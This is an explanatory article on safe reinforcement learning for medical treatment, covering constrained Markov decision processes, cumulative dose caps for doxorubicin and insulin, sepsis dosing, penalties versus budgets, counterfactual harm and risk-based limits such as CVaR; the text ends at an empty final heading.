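# Safe reinforcement learning for medical treatment under limits on whole trajectories

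## Treatment as a sequence of decisions with limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems in which each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. An algorithm tries or studies many sequences of decisions, each scored by its outcome, and works towards a rule that scores well on average. Medicine has many such problems. For example, a doctor repeatedly adjusts a patient's insulin, chemotherapy or blood-pressure drugs, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next.

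Safe reinforcement learning also searches for a good score, but within limits on harm. Some limits apply to one decision at a time, such as a maximum single dose. Others apply to the whole course of treatment and are harder to meet, because the treatment can exceed them even when no single dose looks wrong.

### Sepsis in 18 steps

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, attribute roughly one in five deaths worldwide to it. Two of the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The doctor has to keep deciding how much of each to give.

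Researchers usually divide the patient's stay into four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trace this choice to a 2018 study by Komorowski and colleagues, known as the AI Clinician, and show that nearly all later work copied it. The data often run from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, as in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020). This 72-hour window contains 18 four-hour steps, with one treatment decision at each.

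The *state* describes the patient at a given step. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), it consists of 48 clinical variables, including age, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate and urine output. Choudhary and colleagues group similar patients into 716 possible states.

The *action* is the treatment for that step. Sun and Tang divide each drug into five levels, which gives 25 combinations. For a four-hour step their levels come to:

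| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to 1,000 mL | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 2,000 mL | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment, or probabilities over treatments, for each state. For example, the policy learned in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), which uses slightly different dose levels, recommends no vasopressor and 500 to 960 mL of fluid between hours 4 and 8 in one worked case. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and treatments for one patient, from the first decision to the last.

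The *reward* is a number that the algorithm receives at each step, and the algorithm is trained to maximize the total. Choudhary and colleagues set the reward to 1 at the end if the patient survives and to 0 in every other case. A *discount factor*, written γ, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, survival recorded at the eighteenth step is worth about 0.84, so a slow recovery scores less than a quick one. Choudhary and colleagues raised γ from the usual 0.99 to 1 because they wanted survival to matter more than speed. With γ = 1, the average total reward equals the probability that a patient survives.

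The state should include only what the doctor could have known before choosing the dose, so Sun and Tang pair the measurements from one four-hour window with the treatment given in the next. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), Tang and colleagues found that the large majority of sepsis papers over the past decade, including their own work, got this alignment wrong.

### Adding a cost and a budget

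The reward above does not penalize dangerous states during treatment. If it depends only on survival at the end, a policy can leave blood pressure low for half a day without penalty, as long as the patient survives. Some studies reward improvement in SOFA, a composite score of organ function. That helps, but Yan, Shen and colleagues point out in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) that it does not guarantee that every state in between is safe, and that SOFA omits some variables that would make sensible safety limits.

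Their remedy is a second number, the *cost*, which the model charges at each step for something unsafe and keeps apart from the reward. Say the cost is 1 for every four-hour step in which mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, and 0 otherwise. A patient with three such steps has a total cost of 3. The *budget*, written d, is the largest total that the designers will accept. Together these make a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP:

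> choose the policy that maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]
>
> subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, Σ sums them over the trajectory, and E is the average over patients and chance. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for what happens next. There can be several costs, each with its own budget, such as one for low pressure and another for fluid.

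Because the constraint is on an average, some patients can exceed d while the policy as a whole complies. Alternatives limit the probability of an unsafe trajectory (chance constraints) or the cost of the worst trajectories (conditional value at risk). When d is zero, however, the constraint on the average becomes a ban on unsafe steps, because costs are never negative and their average total can be zero only if practically no trajectory contains an unsafe step. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*, suggest this setting for strict safety guidelines. It suits a forbidden drug combination but would be useless for low blood pressure in sepsis, since many patients arrive with it.

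The length of the time step also matters. A four-hour average can hide a severe twenty-minute drop in blood pressure, and the model will then not count that drop toward the limit.

### How permitted doses add up

In the earlier table of fluid levels, level 2 is a moderate dose of less than a litre over four hours. A policy that chose it at all 18 steps would give between 9 and 18 litres in three days, yet a limit of one litre per step would allow every one of those doses. Patients also lose fluid, so the total given overstates how much stays in the body. For some drugs, though, the cumulative dose is the accepted measure of danger.

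Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug for breast cancer, lymphoma and many other cancers, damages heart muscle, so the total dose a patient can receive over a lifetime is capped. In the UK product information, published by the medicines regulator, the MHRA, the recommended dose is 60 to 75 mg per square metre of body surface (mg/m²) every three weeks when patients get the drug alone. The lifetime cap is 450 to 550 mg/m², reduced to 400 for patients at high risk, such as those over 70 or with earlier heart damage. In the Australian label, MedsInfo's *Adriamycin PI*, the cap is 550, or 450 from the age of 70. The European Society for Medical Oncology's guideline figure is 500, according to *Variability in anthracycline dose conversions and cardiotoxicity monitoring* (Ditta, Jongbloed and colleagues, 2026).

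At 60 mg/m² per cycle, eight cycles total 480 mg/m², which is under the European cap. The ninth cycle, 24 weeks after treatment began, brings the total to 540 mg/m² and exceeds the cap. A check on single doses would still pass the ninth dose because it is identical to the first.

| Lifetime cap (mg/m²) | First breach at 60 mg/m² a cycle | First breach at 75 mg/m² a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | cycle 7 (total 420) | cycle 6 (total 450) |
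| 450 | cycle 8 (total 480) | cycle 7 (total 525) |
| 500 | cycle 9 (total 540) | cycle 7 (total 525) |
| 550 | cycle 10 (total 600) | cycle 8 (total 600) |

In CMDP terms, the cost of a step is the dose in mg/m² and d is the cap, except that the cap applies to each patient separately and not just to the average. The state must include the total dose so far, because today's blood tests alone don't distinguish cycle 3 from cycle 9. The cost must also be undiscounted. With γ = 0.95 per cycle, nine cycles totalling 540 mg/m² would count as about 444 and satisfy a cap of 500, even though the heart has been exposed to the full 540.

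Total dose is only a proxy for the harm that a dose limit is meant to prevent. Pfizer's US prescribing information for *doxorubicin hydrochloride* lists the estimated risk of heart muscle disease as 1 to 2% at a lifetime total of 300 mg/m², 3 to 5% at 400, 5 to 8% at 450 and 6 to 20% at 500. A 60 mg/m² dose therefore adds more risk late in treatment than early. A cap on total dose is a rough way to stop before the risk starts to rise steeply.

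The cumulative dose can also be miscounted. Earlier treatment with related drugs counts toward the limit, so doctors convert those doses into doxorubicin equivalents. Published conversion factors for one such drug, mitoxantrone, range from 2.2 to 10.5 in the comparison by Ditta and colleagues. A dose of 50 mg/m² of mitoxantrone could therefore count as anywhere from 110 to 525 mg/m² of doxorubicin, against a limit of 500 mg/m². A constrained algorithm would enforce the limit using whichever factor its designers chose.

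Doctors also don't treat the caps as absolute. Ditta and colleagues surveyed 43 Dutch hospital pharmacies in 2024, and 47% reported that patients occasionally exceed them. The reasons included curative treatment of high-risk leukaemia and palliative care when no better drug was left. An algorithm's budget allows such exceptions only if someone adds them.

Insulin adds up differently because its effect fades. Suppose, for simplicity, that a dose of rapid-acting insulin wears off evenly over four hours, and that a patient with persistently high blood glucose takes 4 units every hour. Just after the second dose, 7 units are still to act (4 new and 3 left over). After the third there are 9, and after the fourth there are 10, two and a half times a single dose. If glucose then drops below 70 mg/dL, this unsafe step may come hours after the dose that caused it.

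Treatment for type 1 diabetes has to limit the amount of insulin still active in the body, which clinicians call insulin on board, and the time that glucose is too low. A cap on single doses controls neither of these, and a lifetime cap would be pointless because patients need insulin for life.

### A penalty fixes the price, a budget fixes the amount

Many studies discourage harm in a simpler way, by subtracting it from the reward. The algorithm maximises average total reward minus λ times average total harm, where λ is a weight that the designers choose in advance. This weight sets how much extra reward offsets a unit of harm but, unlike a CMDP, the method sets no limit on average total harm.

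In an invented example, sepsis policy A saves 80% of patients with an average of 1 unsafe step per patient, B saves 84% with 3, and C saves 86% with 6. If the average is limited to 3, the algorithm selects B. If each unsafe step is penalized instead, the algorithm selects B only when the penalty is between about 0.007 and 0.02 of a life saved per step. A smaller penalty selects C, and a larger one selects A. Clinicians don't usually think in those units, and a designer who guesses 0.005 will get an average of 6 unsafe steps per patient without having chosen that number.

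Even a well-chosen penalty can stop working when conditions change. A penalty of 0.01 per unsafe step selects B. In a hospital where C saves 88% of patients and all else is equal, the same penalty selects C, and the average number of unsafe steps doubles from 3 to 6. A limit of 3 unsafe steps on average still selects B.

Budgets have their own drawbacks. Someone must choose d, and the evidence for the choice may be as thin as the evidence for a price. A policy gets no credit for harm avoided once it is under the limit. And if no policy can meet the budget, the problem has no solution, whereas a penalty always returns something. Where doctors really can say how much of one harm they would trade for one benefit, a price is the honest way to write that down. For a lifetime cap on a drug, they have stated an amount, and the model should use it. (Many CMDP algorithms do use a price internally,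 but they keep adjusting it until the cost fits the budget.)

A recent simulation shows that a larger penalty on an outcome can fail to reduce it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, Liu (2026) trained a prescribing policy on a single reward that combined cure, antibiotic resistance, drug cost and side effects. The policy did better than random prescribing: 48% of bacteria were resistant at the end, compared with 63% under random prescribing. But the version trained with the highest penalty on resistance ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the other versions.

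With perfect optimisation, raising the penalty on a harm can never increase the average amount of that harm. So either training did not find the best policy, or the penalised quantity differed from the resistance that Liu measured at the end. Liu did not test an explicit limit, which might have had the same problem but would at least have given a figure to check the result against.

### Learning from patients, simulators and records

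A textbook reinforcement learning algorithm learns *online*, meaning that it acts, observes the result, and adjusts. It has to try actions to learn whether they are good, including some that turn out to be terrible, which is harmless in a video game.

Direct exploration on patients would lead to deaths. In the sepsis simulator of Choudhary and colleagues, choosing doses at random leads to 78% survival, against 88% for the best possible policy, a difference of ten deaths per hundred simulated patients. This understates the harm of random dosing, because the simulator replaces any treatment that doctors gave fewer than 20 times in a given state with a random pick from the more common ones, so the most extreme choices never happen. Nambiar and colleagues call direct exploration on patients unsafe and infeasible, and Yan and colleagues describe it as strictly prohibited. Clinical trials do assign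 treatments at random, but they have safeguards that an algorithm early in its training lacks. An ethics committee has judged each option defensible, patients have consented, and there are rules for stopping early.

That leaves two substitutes. One is to learn online inside a simulator, where mistakes harm no patients and the designers can count every unsafe step, but the policy is only as good as the simulated patient. Choudhary and colleagues built their simulator from the records of about 17,000 people and say nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

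The other is *offline* learning, which uses only recorded treatment. Its central difficulty is that the records don't show what would have happened under treatments doctors did not give. Nambiar and colleagues explain that standard algorithms tend to overrate treatments missing from the data because there are no bad outcomes to correct the estimate. Newer methods lower the estimated value of such treatments or exclude them. Yan and colleagues add that this is not enough over a whole trajectory, because a series of doses that are each common in the records can still bring a patient into a condition that few recorded patients were in.

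The cost has the same problem as the reward. An offline algorithm can only estimate what cost a policy would have incurred, so where the records are sparse, a policy may stay within the limit according to that estimate but exceed it in patients.

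## Why some violations cost patients more than others

In the sepsis example, every unsafe step had a cost of 1. The same rule would be wrong for someone on insulin, because it would treat an hour of low glucose as no worse than an hour of high glucose. Low glucose from too much insulin can cause a coma or death within hours, while high glucose mostly takes years to damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

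In intensive care, the difference in harm between low and high glucose is smaller. *Reprogramming of basic metabolic pathways in microbial sepsis* lists sudden cardiac arrest and coma among the effects of severely low glucose, and kidney injury, liver dysfunction and muscle weakness among those of severely high glucose. Doctors therefore had a reason to lower glucose aggressively, and several trials tested whether they should.

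### Trials of tight glucose control

In 2001, researchers at one hospital reported that a glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL reduced deaths among 1,548 surgical intensive-care patients, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. Their second trial, in 1,200 medical patients, found less illness but no fewer deaths. Many professional bodies recommended the target anyway. But *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome* reports that glucose had fallen below about 40 mg/dL in 5.1% of patients in the first trial and 18.7% in the second.

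In a much larger trial, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, the NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators (2009) randomly assigned 6,104 adults whom doctors expected to need at least three days of intensive care to a glucose target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL or 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group, which is one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. According to 2 Minute Medicine, tight control also raised the odds of severe hypoglycaemia (very low glucose) to 14.7 times those in the other group. The review *Is intensive glucose control bad for critically ill patients?* reports that none of the large trials after 2001 reproduced the early drop in deaths, and all of them found more hypoglycaemia.

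It is unclear whether low glucose caused the extra deaths. In a later analysis of the NICE-SUGAR data, summarised in *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient*, mortality was 23.5% among patients who never had low glucose, 28.5% among those whose glucose fell to between 40 and 70 mg/dL, and 35.4% among those whose glucose fell below 40. But sepsis, kidney injury and liver failure all make low glucose more likely and also kill patients directly. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) leaves three explanations open: low glucose in general, the insulin itself, or occasional severe hypoglycaemia.

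The ACCORD trial raises the same doubt outside intensive care. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, randomised 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The trial measured glucose control by glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous few months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the intensive group aimed for under 6.0% and the standard group for 7.0 to 7.9%. The investigators stopped early, after 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or roughly 5% against 4%. The combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. More patients in the intensive group had hypoglycaemia severe enough to need another person's help.

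Even so, few of the deaths were attributable to hypoglycaemia, and MDedge reports that no obvious cause explained the excess. If something else about intensive treatment killed the ACCORD patients, an insulin policy could lead to similar excess deaths while staying within its limit on time below 70 mg/dL.

### A sepsis drug that looked worth the risk

In the glucose trials, tight control caused more hypoglycaemia and, in the largest trial, more deaths. In other cases it isn't clear whether treating or withholding treatment does more harm. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In the PROWESS trial of 1,690 patients, 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and mortality was 6 percentage points lower with the drug. In a separate analysis, serious bleeding rose by 1.5 percentage points.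 By these figures, the drug prevented four deaths for each serious bleed it caused, so withholding it looked more harmful.

The US FDA approved Xigris in 2001, and the manufacturer withdrew it ten years later. Wu and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to growing evidence of adverse effects, but the title of the FDA notice they cite gives a different reason, the failure to show a survival benefit. If Xigris never improved survival, no benefit offset the bleeding. A designer who took cost weights from PROWESS would have favoured treatment for a decade because of one trial.

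Right heart catheterisation was also controversial. Doctors thread a tube through a vein into the heart to measure pressures there, which helps them choose fluids and drugs. A 1996 study by Connors and colleagues raised the concern that the procedure might not help and might harm many patients.

### Four ways in which harms differ

These cases suggest several reasons for giving two violations different costs. One is that patients can recover from some violations, such as high glucose that a policy corrects at the next step, but not from those that kill them. A simple count of unsafe steps can rank a death as safer than a survival, because costs stop accumulating when the trajectory ends. A patient who dies after two unsafe steps has a total cost of 2, while one who survives six has a total of 6. Designers can prevent this by adding a large cost for death or by continuing to add costs after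 it.

How quickly harm develops also matters. When harm comes on fast, the next decision may come too late to prevent it, so the limit has to apply before the dose is given. Slow harm may appear only after the trajectory ends. A trajectory that lasts three days, or even a year, won't contain kidney failure from ten years of high glucose, so the designers have to penalize something they can measure now, such as hours above 180 mg/dL, and hope that it predicts the later damage.

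Treatment can harm patients, as the sepsis drug Xigris did by causing bleeding, but so can withholding it, because untreated sepsis can be fatal. If the cost function includes only doses and their side effects, a policy that never treats anyone will never violate the safety limit.

Finally, very different distributions of violations can have the same average. Among 100 patients, the average is 0.1 unsafe steps per patient whether one patient has ten or ten patients have one each. If patients recover from a single low reading but not from ten in a row, the first case is much worse, yet a constraint on the average permits both or neither. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average number of unsafe steps among the worst trajectories, can rule out the first case and allow the second.

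### Weights, separate budgets and the Magni function

The simplest way to make one violation count for more is to give it a larger weight. Suppose an hour of low glucose has a weight of 5, an hour of high glucose has a weight of 1, and the daily limit on the weighted total is 10. A policy can then average two low hours a day and no high ones, ten high hours and no low ones, or any mixture with the same total. The algorithm can therefore trade five high hours for one more low hour whenever that improves the reward.

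With separate limits of, say, one low hour and eight high hours a day, a policy that has used up its low hour can't get another by reducing the high ones. The designers don't have to state how many high hours count as much as one low hour, but they do have to choose two limits.

Either way, a threshold treats a reading of 69 mg/dL like a reading of 40. The Magni risk function avoids this by making the cost rise smoothly as glucose moves away from a safe level. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used the negative of this risk as the reward in their work on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. For a glucose level G in mg/dL:

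> risk(G) = 10 × [ 3.35506 × ( (ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]²

(Fox and colleagues printed the inner bracket in the wrong place, which would make the risk rise steadily with glucose. The version here follows Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, and restores the factor of 10 that they leave out.)

At 50 mg/dL, ln G is 3.912, and raising it to the power 0.8353 gives 3.125. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.668. Multiplying by 3.35506 gives −2.242, the square of that is 5.03, and the risk is 50.3. Other levels work out as follows:

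| Glucose (mg/dL) | Magni risk |
|---|---|
| 40 | 75.3 |
| 50 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 22.3 |
| 110 | 2.5 |
| 139 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 15.7 |
| 280 | 22.3 |
| 400 | 50.3 |

Risk is lowest at 139 mg/dL, which is well above the intensive target in NICE-SUGAR but within the conventional one. A fall of 89 from that level, to 50, carries the same risk as a rise of 261, to 400. An hour at 50 carries as much risk as 3.2 hours at 250. Fox and colleagues give the risk at both 70 and 280 as 25. The constants they print give 22.3 at both, so the balance between low and high is still as they intended.

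However, the figure of 3.2 did not come from a trial. NICE-SUGAR compared two targets, and we can't tell from its death rates how many hours at 250 do as much damage as an hour at 50. Like any single weighted total, the function also lets a policy offset more time at 50 with less time at 250. It scores each reading separately, so twelve scattered five-minute dips to 50 count the same as a continuous hour there.

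Because the reward is never positive, an algorithm can improve its total by ending the trajectory early, which happens in the simulator when glucose reaches a lethal level. Fox and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for death, subtracting 100,000 whenever glucose left the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. The highest risk inside the range is about 359 per step, at 10 mg/dL. With their discount factor of 0.99, even an endless run of such steps adds up to only 35,900, so the penalty is large enough to remove the incentive to end the trajectory early.

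### Harm compared with the alternative

An unsafe step doesn't show that treatment was to blame, because a patient who arrives with sepsis and low blood pressure will have some unsafe steps under any policy. A different approach is to compare the patient's outcome with the one they would have had under another treatment. If the other treatment would have led to a better outcome, the treatment given did *counterfactual harm*.

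Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four imaginary patients, who each have either surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but half of those decisions leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total by one point, to 18 + 11 = 29, and reduces the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

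They define the harm rate of treatment a, compared with a reference treatment a′, for patients in state x:

> harm rate = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) given state x )

Y(a) is the patient's outcome under a, and Y(a′) is the outcome the same patient would have had under a′. The rate ignores how large the difference is, so Li and colleagues also define a *harm value*, the average amount lost. Their algorithm subtracts β times the harm rate from the reward at each step, where β is a penalty the designers choose. They also describe a CMDP version, in which the expected total of the harm rates over a trajectory must stay below a limit δ.

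The comparison covers only the immediate outcome of each step. An operation that leaves a patient weaker this month but healthier for years afterwards would count as harm, even though the algorithm counts the later benefit in its total reward. For treatments that make patients worse at first, a comparison of whole trajectories would make more sense, but it would be much harder to estimate.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With β = 5, the outcome was 16% lower, at 5.11, and the harm rate was 70% lower, at 0.081. They call the outcomes comparable, which understates the 16% loss. The outcomes and harm rates are also only estimates from synthetic records.

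### A rule for whom to treat

Wu and colleagues work out the best policy for a simpler case, with one decision and two outcomes, such as survival and death. The *benefit rate* is the share of similar patients who survive only if treated, and the harm rate is the share who survive only if untreated. The designers choose the largest share of the whole population that treatment may harm. If treating everyone with a positive average effect would exceed that limit, the best policy treats a patient only when

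> benefit rate > (1 + β) × harm rate

The limit determines β, and a stricter limit makes β larger. At β = 0, the rule is to treat whenever treatment helps more patients than it harms, while at β = 1, treatment must help more than two patients for each one it harms.

Wu and colleagues compare two groups of patients. A drug helps 80% of the first group and harms 20%, while it helps 60% of the second and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both groups, so an ordinary algorithm cannot distinguish them. The harm rule always recommends treating the second group, but it recommends treating the first only if 0.8 is greater than (1 + β) × 0.2, which requires β to be below 3.

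### What no amount of data can show

The rule depends on a number that nobody can observe. Each patient either gets the treatment or goes without it, so the data show how many survive in each case but not whether the same people would survive in both.

In the PROWESS trial, about 75% of patients survived with the drug and 69% without it. The drug could have saved 6% of patients and killed none. It could also have saved 31% and killed 25%, in which case everyone who died on the drug would have lived without it. The survival rates fit both possibilities and everything in between. At β = 1, the rule approves the drug only if it killed fewer than 6% of patients. A trial with more patients would measure the survival rates more precisely, but it wouldn't determine how many patients the drug killed.

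Any harm limit of this kind therefore depends on an assumption. Wu and colleagues' most cautious strategy uses the highest harm rate consistent with the data, here 25%. They consider this too pessimistic in practice and suggest asking experts how closely a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Frail patients tend to do badly either way, which suggests a positive correlation. For PROWESS, assuming this alone lowers the maximum to about 17%, still far above 6%.

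Li and colleagues face the same problem with a correlation parameter, ρ, which they advise varying to see whether the conclusions hold. In their HIV study, they trained policies with ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1. But they report the same harm rate, 0.268, in all three cases for the policy trained without regard to harm, although the harm rate depends on ρ in their formula. They seem to have varied ρ in training but held it fixed in evaluation. If so, the study doesn't show how much the reported harm rates depend on the assumed value of ρ.

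### Limits on harm can reward undertreatment

A harm rate measured against "no treatment" or "milder treatment" counts only the harm from treating more aggressively. In the example of the four patients, surgery at the second step gives a total of 12 and medication 11, even though surgery is the worse choice for half the patients. At least one of the others must therefore gain from surgery, and the gains must exceed the losses. When the policy switches everyone to medication, the patients who would have gained from surgery are worse off, but the harm rate doesn't include their loss because medication is the reference.

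A limit can make more patients miss a benefit than it spares from harm. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a 5% limit reduced the harm rate from 15% to 5%, while the share of patients with a good outcome fell from 56% to 52%, a drop they describe as minor. If 10 in 100 patients avoid harm and the number with a good outcome still falls by 4, then 14 in 100 must have missed a benefit.

Wu and colleagues' study of right heart catheterisation shows how strongly the harm limit affects treatment. Doctors catheterised 38% of the 5,735 critically ill patients in the records. A policy that maximised estimated survival alone would have catheterised 75%. Under a 5% harm limit, the two most cautious strategies would have catheterised 38 to 40%, and under a 2% limit, significantly fewer. Wu and colleagues warn that a badly chosen limit can produce a policy that treats no one.

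One argument for some asymmetry is the medical principle of doing no harm, which both papers cite. Many doctors regard an injury they caused as worse than one they failed to prevent. A more practical argument is that a promised benefit can disappear while the side effects remain, as happened with Xigris. That justifies discounting uncertain benefits, but not ignoring the harm of withholding a treatment that clearly works, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, without which patients can die within days.

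A missed benefit lowers the reward, so omissions already count to some extent. If harm from treatment carries a fixed penalty, the algorithm weighs that harm against the missed benefit. But if harm from treatment is limited by a budget and harm from withholding appears only in the reward, limiting harm from treatment takes priority whenever the two conflict.

It is better to constrain omissions separately, and one way is to limit the time a patient spends in a harmful condition, whatever caused it. If an insulin policy has a limit on hours above 180 mg/dL as well as one on hours below 70, it can't look safe by doing nothing. NICE-SUGAR supports using both limits, since the group with fewer deaths still had an upper target of 180.

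Another way is to compare with an existing policy instead of a fixed treatment, as Li and colleagues allow. If that policy is usual care, withholding a drug that doctors would have given counts as harm whenever the patient would have done better with it. This still misses any omission that is also part of usual care. Wu and colleagues also suggest reversing the problem, so that the algorithm minimises harm while keeping the benefit above a set minimum.

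These additions can make the problem impossible to solve. For the group in which a drug helps 80% of patients and harms 20%, the designers might allow at most 5% harm from treatment and 5% from withholding it. Treating everyone would harm 20%, treating no one would deny the drug to the 80% it would help, and treating some patients at random can't meet both limits either. The designers then have to decide which limit to relax.

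## What it can mean to limit a whole trajectory

Suppose two sepsis policies each treat 100 patients for 72 hours, and the model records every hour whether blood pressure is too low. Under policy A, every patient has 2 unsafe hours. Under policy B, 95 patients have none and the other 5 have 40 each. Both policies lead to 200 unsafe hours, or 2 per patient, so a limit on the average treats them as equally safe, though a doctor might well disagree.

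Let C be one patient's total cost, which here is the number of unsafe hours. C varies between patients, and a designer can limit it in at least five ways. The second row of the table uses a budget d of 10 hours.

| What the designer limits | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[C] ≤ d | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Probability that the total exceeds the budget | P(C > d) ≤ δ | 0% | 5% |
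| Probability that any step is unsafe | P(cₜ > 0 at some step t) ≤ δ | 100% | 5% |
| Average total among the worst 5% of trajectories | CVaR(C) ≤ d | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Total on every trajectory | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | 2 hours at most | 40 hours at most |

The last four can separate A from B, but which policy counts as safer depends on which of the four is used. Policy B keeps far more patients from having any low pressure, but the few it fails to protect fare much worse.

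### The average and two probabilities

The limit on the average is the CMDP constraint described earlier, under which patients may spend an average of no more than d hours at low pressure. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count it among the most popular limits because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so the same methods can handle both. It is the right limit if every unsafe hour does the same damage, regardless of which patient experiences it.

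A limit on P(C > d) caps the share of patients who exceed the budget d. For example, at most 5% of patients may spend more than 10 hours at low pressure. Policy A passes easily and B just passes. B would still pass if its five patients had 70 unsafe hours each, because the probability depends on how many patients exceed the budget, not by how much. The choice of d can also reverse the ranking. With a budget of 1 hour, every patient under A exceeds it, compared with 5% under B.

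A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that any step is unsafe, taking all the steps together. It suits events that should not happen even once. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses it for robots that must not collide with anything. A medical equivalent of a collision would be a serious bleed or a hypoglycaemic coma. In the sepsis example, B would meet a 5% limit but A would not.

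Under this limit, one unsafe hour makes a patient's whole trajectory count as unsafe, and another 39 make no difference to the constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that had to minimise an operating cost, which acts as a negative reward, while keeping the probability of failure under a limit. They let some trajectories fail because this lowered the average operating cost. In the simplest test environment, that cost averaged 16.38 on safe trajectories and 0.96 on unsafe ones.

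The proposed remedy is to optimise performance on the safe trajectories alone, so that the policy no longer benefits from the lower operating cost of failed ones. The operating cost of unsafe trajectories then rose to 6.85, while that of safe ones hardly changed, at 16.23. In medicine, this remedy would be risky by itself because, if the reward were survival, the policy would receive no reward for saving a patient who had already had an unsafe hour.

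### The worst 5%

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total cost among the worst trajectories, where the designers choose the share α that counts as worst. At α = 5%, it is the average for the five worst-off patients in every hundred. The general formula also works when many patients have the same total:

> CVaR(C) = the minimum over z of { z + E[ max(C − z, 0) ] / α }

Here z is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess over it, divided by α. For policy A, z = 2 gives 2 + 0 = 2. For B, z = 0 gives 0 + 2/0.05 = 40, and no other threshold gives a lower value.

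At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest total that any patient could have. At α = 10%, B's CVaR falls from 40 to 20, because the worst ten patients now include five with no unsafe hours.

A policy that meets a CVaR budget of d at 5% also meets that budget on average, and no more than 5% of its patients exceed it. Neither of these weaker limits guarantees the CVaR limit with the same budget, but a strict enough limit on the average does, because costs are never negative and the worst 5% of patients can't account for more than the total unsafe hours. If the average over all patients is 2, the worst 5% can average at most 2/0.05 = 40, so B is as unequal as a policy can be at that level.

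However, to keep the worst-5% average under 10 hours this way, the designers would have to limit the overall average to half an hour. That limit is stricter than necessary, because it would reject policy A, under which nobody has more than 2 hours.

Some methods for choosing treatments use a *quantile* instead, which is a cut-off that a given share of patients fall below. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) maximises a chosen quantile of the patient's total outcome. This focuses on patients who do badly, but unlike CVaR, a quantile does not change if the patients below the cut-off do even worse.

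### When harm grows faster than exposure

The case for limiting the worst trajectories is strongest when long exposure does disproportionate damage, as it does with doxorubicin. By the risk estimates in the drug's US label, if every patient received a lifetime total of 400 mg/m², 3 to 5% would develop heart muscle disease. If half received 300 and half received 500, the average dose would still be 400, but 3.5 to 11% would develop the disease.

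Suppose that damage from low blood pressure grows with the square of the number of unsafe hours (an invented curve). Policy A then causes 4 units of damage per patient, and policy B causes an average of 80.

Designers who know how harm grows with unsafe hours can build that curve into the cost. If they assign a cost of 1 to a patient's first unsafe hour, 3 to the second, 5 to the third and so on, the total equals the square of the number of unsafe hours. An ordinary limit on the average total can then allow a policy that averages 4 and rule out one that averages 80. The state must include the number of unsafe hours so far. Designers who know only that long exposure is especially bad can use CVaR, which is cruder.

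Harm can also level off as unsafe hours add up. If the first unsafe hour does nearly all the damage, policy A harms 100 patients and policy B harms 5. A CVaR limit on unsafe hours would then wrongly favour policy A, whereas a joint chance constraint would favour policy B.

### A budget that holds for every patient

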